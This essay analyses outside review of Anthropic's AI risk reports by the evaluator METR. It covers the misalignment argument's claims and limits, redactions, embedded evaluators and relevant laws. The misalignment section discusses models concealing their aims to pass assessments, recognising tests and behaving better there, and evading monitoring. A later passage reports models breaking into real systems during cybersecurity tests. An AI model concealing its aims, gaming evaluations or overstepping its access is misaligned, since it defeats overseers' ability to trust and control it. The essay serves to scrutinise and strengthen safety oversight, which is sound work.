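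METR takes no payment for this work and is funded by donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research. Its standing also depends partly on companies giving it access, so it has some reason to avoid conflict with them, although an evaluator known for going easy on companies would soon lose its value to everyone else. The rules do not cover past working relationships either, such as METR's with Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy. None of this shows that METR's reviews are biased, but their conclusions would be more convincing if a second reviewer with a different history agreed.

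The outside reviewer cannot block a risk report or the plans that result from it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any resulting plans for a model before the board and trust receive the report. The reviewer gets it within a week of the board and trust and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and trust consider the report.

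### The argument that misaligned models pose little risk

The August report covers three dangers: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside walk-through, notes that Anthropic formalised its argument only for misalignment. The misalignment section is therefore the best part of the report for seeing what a reviewer can and cannot check.

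The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims. "Pervasive" misalignment would affect a model's behaviour generally, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in certain situations.

| Claim | What tests can contribute | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Attempts at hidden or deceptive tasks | Whether the models showed all they can do |
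| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | How often the known faults appear | How much damage they could do |
| 3. Unknown severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | An alignment assessment and experiments with training | Whether the lines of evidence add up |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | A search of many circumstances | What the search missed |
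| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | How often monitoring catches planted misbehaviour | Whether real misbehaviour would look similar |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | The same tests of monitoring | How a model that is misaligned throughout would act |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Very little | Nearly everything |
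| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Security tests | Who might tamper with a model, and how |

Claim 3 matters most, because if it is wrong, the safeguards in claim 6 are only "somewhat likely" to work. Anthropic supports claim 3 with four lines of evidence. Experience with its earlier models and the alignment assessment each suggest that such a fault is unlikely. Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial and the particular methods used to train these models each suggest that it is somewhat unlikely. None of the four would justify "very unlikely" alone, so the claim depends on how they combine.

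Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say that experience with earlier models puts the chance of a severe hidden fault at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the other three kinds of evidence are independent and each cuts the odds to a third, the odds become

1 to 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1 to 108

which is a chance of about 0.9%. But if the three share a weakness, so that together they are worth only one of them, the odds are 1 to 12 and the chance is nearly 8%. Suppose also that the safeguards would prevent a catastrophe in 60% of cases. The remaining risk is then about 0.4% in the first case and 3% in the second, provided that a misaligned model would attempt something catastrophic and could carry it out. Claim 1 is there to cast doubt on the last part.

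The alignment assessment and Anthropic's experience with earlier models plausibly share a weakness. A model that is good at concealing its aims could pass the assessment, and if earlier models were also good at it, Anthropic's experience with them would be falsely reassuring. Evidence about how the company trained the models is more independent because it does not rely on catching a model misbehaving.

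Anthropic lists four limitations, which mostly affect the same few claims. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, which would undermine claim 1. Abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide. Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks and behave better in them than elsewhere. Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

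The report includes Claude's review of this assessment. That may well be a good way to find gaps in the logic, but it is poor evidence of whether Claude is trustworthy.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, up from "very low" in February (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The change counts in favour of the process, because a company that only wanted reassurance could have kept the old rating and few outsiders would have been able to object.

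### METR's reviews

METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept its conclusions.

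A reviewer in this position can check whether the claims support the conclusion and whether the public report leaves out anything in the internal one. It can't check whether Anthropic summarized a test accurately. In the table's terms, METR was well placed to assess the judgements but poorly placed to assess the measurements that they rely on.

The November reviews of automated research were much more thorough. METR read the private risk report and had benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic progress, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with staff. thezvi reports that METR gave Anthropic a full assessment of around 100 pages. The terms differed from October's, and both differ from what the policy promises for a compulsory review.

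| | Compulsory review under version 3.4 | October: misalignment | November: automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | The report, redacted only for legal reasons | The internal report | The private report, extensive internal data and interviews |
| What Anthropic can remove from the review | Confidential information | Anything, including the whole review | Any non-public information |
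| What it did remove | No such review yet | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's only protection against misleading redactions was the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR used that right in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

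The deeper access uncovered a more specific estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public risk report, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding it up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

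Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best guess. But a factor of two is also the threshold in its policy, so readers most needed to know that Anthropic might be over it. Nobody could have noticed the omission without seeing the private version, and this is the clearest case so far of outside review correcting the record.

Outside review also led indirectly to a second discovery. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search that followed, through some 481 million transcripts, which found no others as serious. Anthropic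 found the fourth break-in itself because it was preparing its records for an outside reader, a benefit of review that doesn't appear in a reviewer's conclusions.

More access narrowed the question of research speed but did not settle it. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together, which left it unclear whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

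Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied to the November findings in a statement that ETV Bharat printed. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In their defence, he said that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. The second point is a real reason for secrecy, but it applies only to the public. A second expert group under the same confidentiality rules could check METR's reading with no greater risk of a leak to competitors than METR's own access already carried.

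### Right answer, weak argument

METR has several times accepted that the risk was low without being satisfied by Anthropic's case for it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, which METR accepted largely because of other evidence. Reviewing the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold.

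If the only question is whether today's models are dangerous, this is roughly a pass with some criticism of the paperwork. METR has its own grounds for thinking they are not, and it is mildly reassuring that two groups reached the same answer for partly different reasons.

But a policy has to keep working as models become more dangerous, and for that, a risk report's argument matters more than its conclusion. Suppose two methods for writing risk reports both correctly rate a safe model as low-risk 95% of the time. The sound method wrongly rates a dangerous model as low-risk 10% of the time, and the weak method does so 60% of the time.

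| Chance that a model is dangerous before the report | After a "low" rating by the sound method | After a "low" rating by the weak method |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 7% |
| 40% | 7% | 30% |

In the first row, both methods are nearly always right when they find the risk low, so a reviewer who checks the answers will find few errors. In the second row, almost a third of the weak method's low-risk findings are wrong. A run of correct conclusions about safe models is therefore weak evidence that the method is good, because a method that always answered "low" would have the same record.

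So a reviewer's objections to the argument are the part of the review that bears on the policy, and an assessor should check whether the next report fixes them. Anthropic's work on research speed shows some sign of this. METR asked in early 2026 for indicators that change earlier, and Anthropic published one in September. If METR needs its own evidence to reach Anthropic's conclusion a third or fourth time, the safety of the decision will depend more on METR than on the policy.

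### Other people who can check

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the misalignment risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. The report was a pilot about the risk itself, so it did not grade the companies' policies, but it gave an outsider's view of several companies in the same month, which a company's own report can't provide.

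In October Anthropic went further and gave METR researchers the same access as its employees. Such embedded evaluators can in principle see what a finished report leaves out, like a proposal to delay a model that leadership rejected. Jurkovic and colleagues did their review under older terms that gave them less access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

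Security professionals quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagreed about how much this would achieve. One called it the best news he had seen all week, but Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs doubted that six people could audit a frontier company. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examination, and Krell replied that large banks get teams of resident examiners backed by decades of established process.

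The search for break-ins illustrates his worry about volume. A first scan of the 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million for closer inspection. Six people each working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 13 years to read them at one minute per transcript. Anthropic used Claude for the job. The evaluators will also have to use AI for much of their reading, and if they use the company's own models, they will be relying on the systems they are assessing.

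The bank comparison has another weakness. Banks are legally required to accept their examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR. An evaluator with no legal right of access has to consider whether the company will invite it again.

Anthropic's staff are the largest group with inside knowledge. They can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one recipient must be an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a quarterly summary. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. These channels are good for catching broken rules but less suited to catching rules that were too weak to begin with, because an employee can't report a weak rule as a breach.

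### What the law checks

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both make it harder for a large developer to have no policy or to ignore the one it has. They do much less to prevent a company from writing an undemanding policy and following it. The European Union's code of practice constrains a policy's content slightly more because it calls for measurable risk tiers, but a company could still set its tiers too high.

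| Check | Does the policy exist, and does the company follow it? | Is the policy or its argument any good? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review of a risk report | Partly | Yes |
| Yearly procedural review | Yes | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially | Potentially, depending on their remit |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes | Mostly not |
| EU code of practice | Yes | In part, through its requirements for risk tiers |

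The laws and the reviews may concern different documents. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. Where a law like SB 53 sets its own definition, the company addresses it in a separate compliance framework. METR's criticism of a risk report is therefore not necessarily evidence about whether Anthropic has obeyed the law, nor does a clean legal record show that the report was sound.

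A government could obtain the private evidence by other means. thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see METR's full report. They would at least learn what the public version left out, though they would need their own experts to interpret it.

None of these arrangements includes the strongest kind of check, an outside reviewer who can reject a developer's safety case. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and which of those cases are adequate. In his reply to Nathan Calvin, Amodei also said that he had argued in June for governments to have the power to block a model's release, and that Anthropic had wanted a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. METR could only publish its objection to February's section on automated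 research and wait for the next report. A reviewer with the power to reject that section as inadequately supported could have made Anthropic improve the argument before relying on it.
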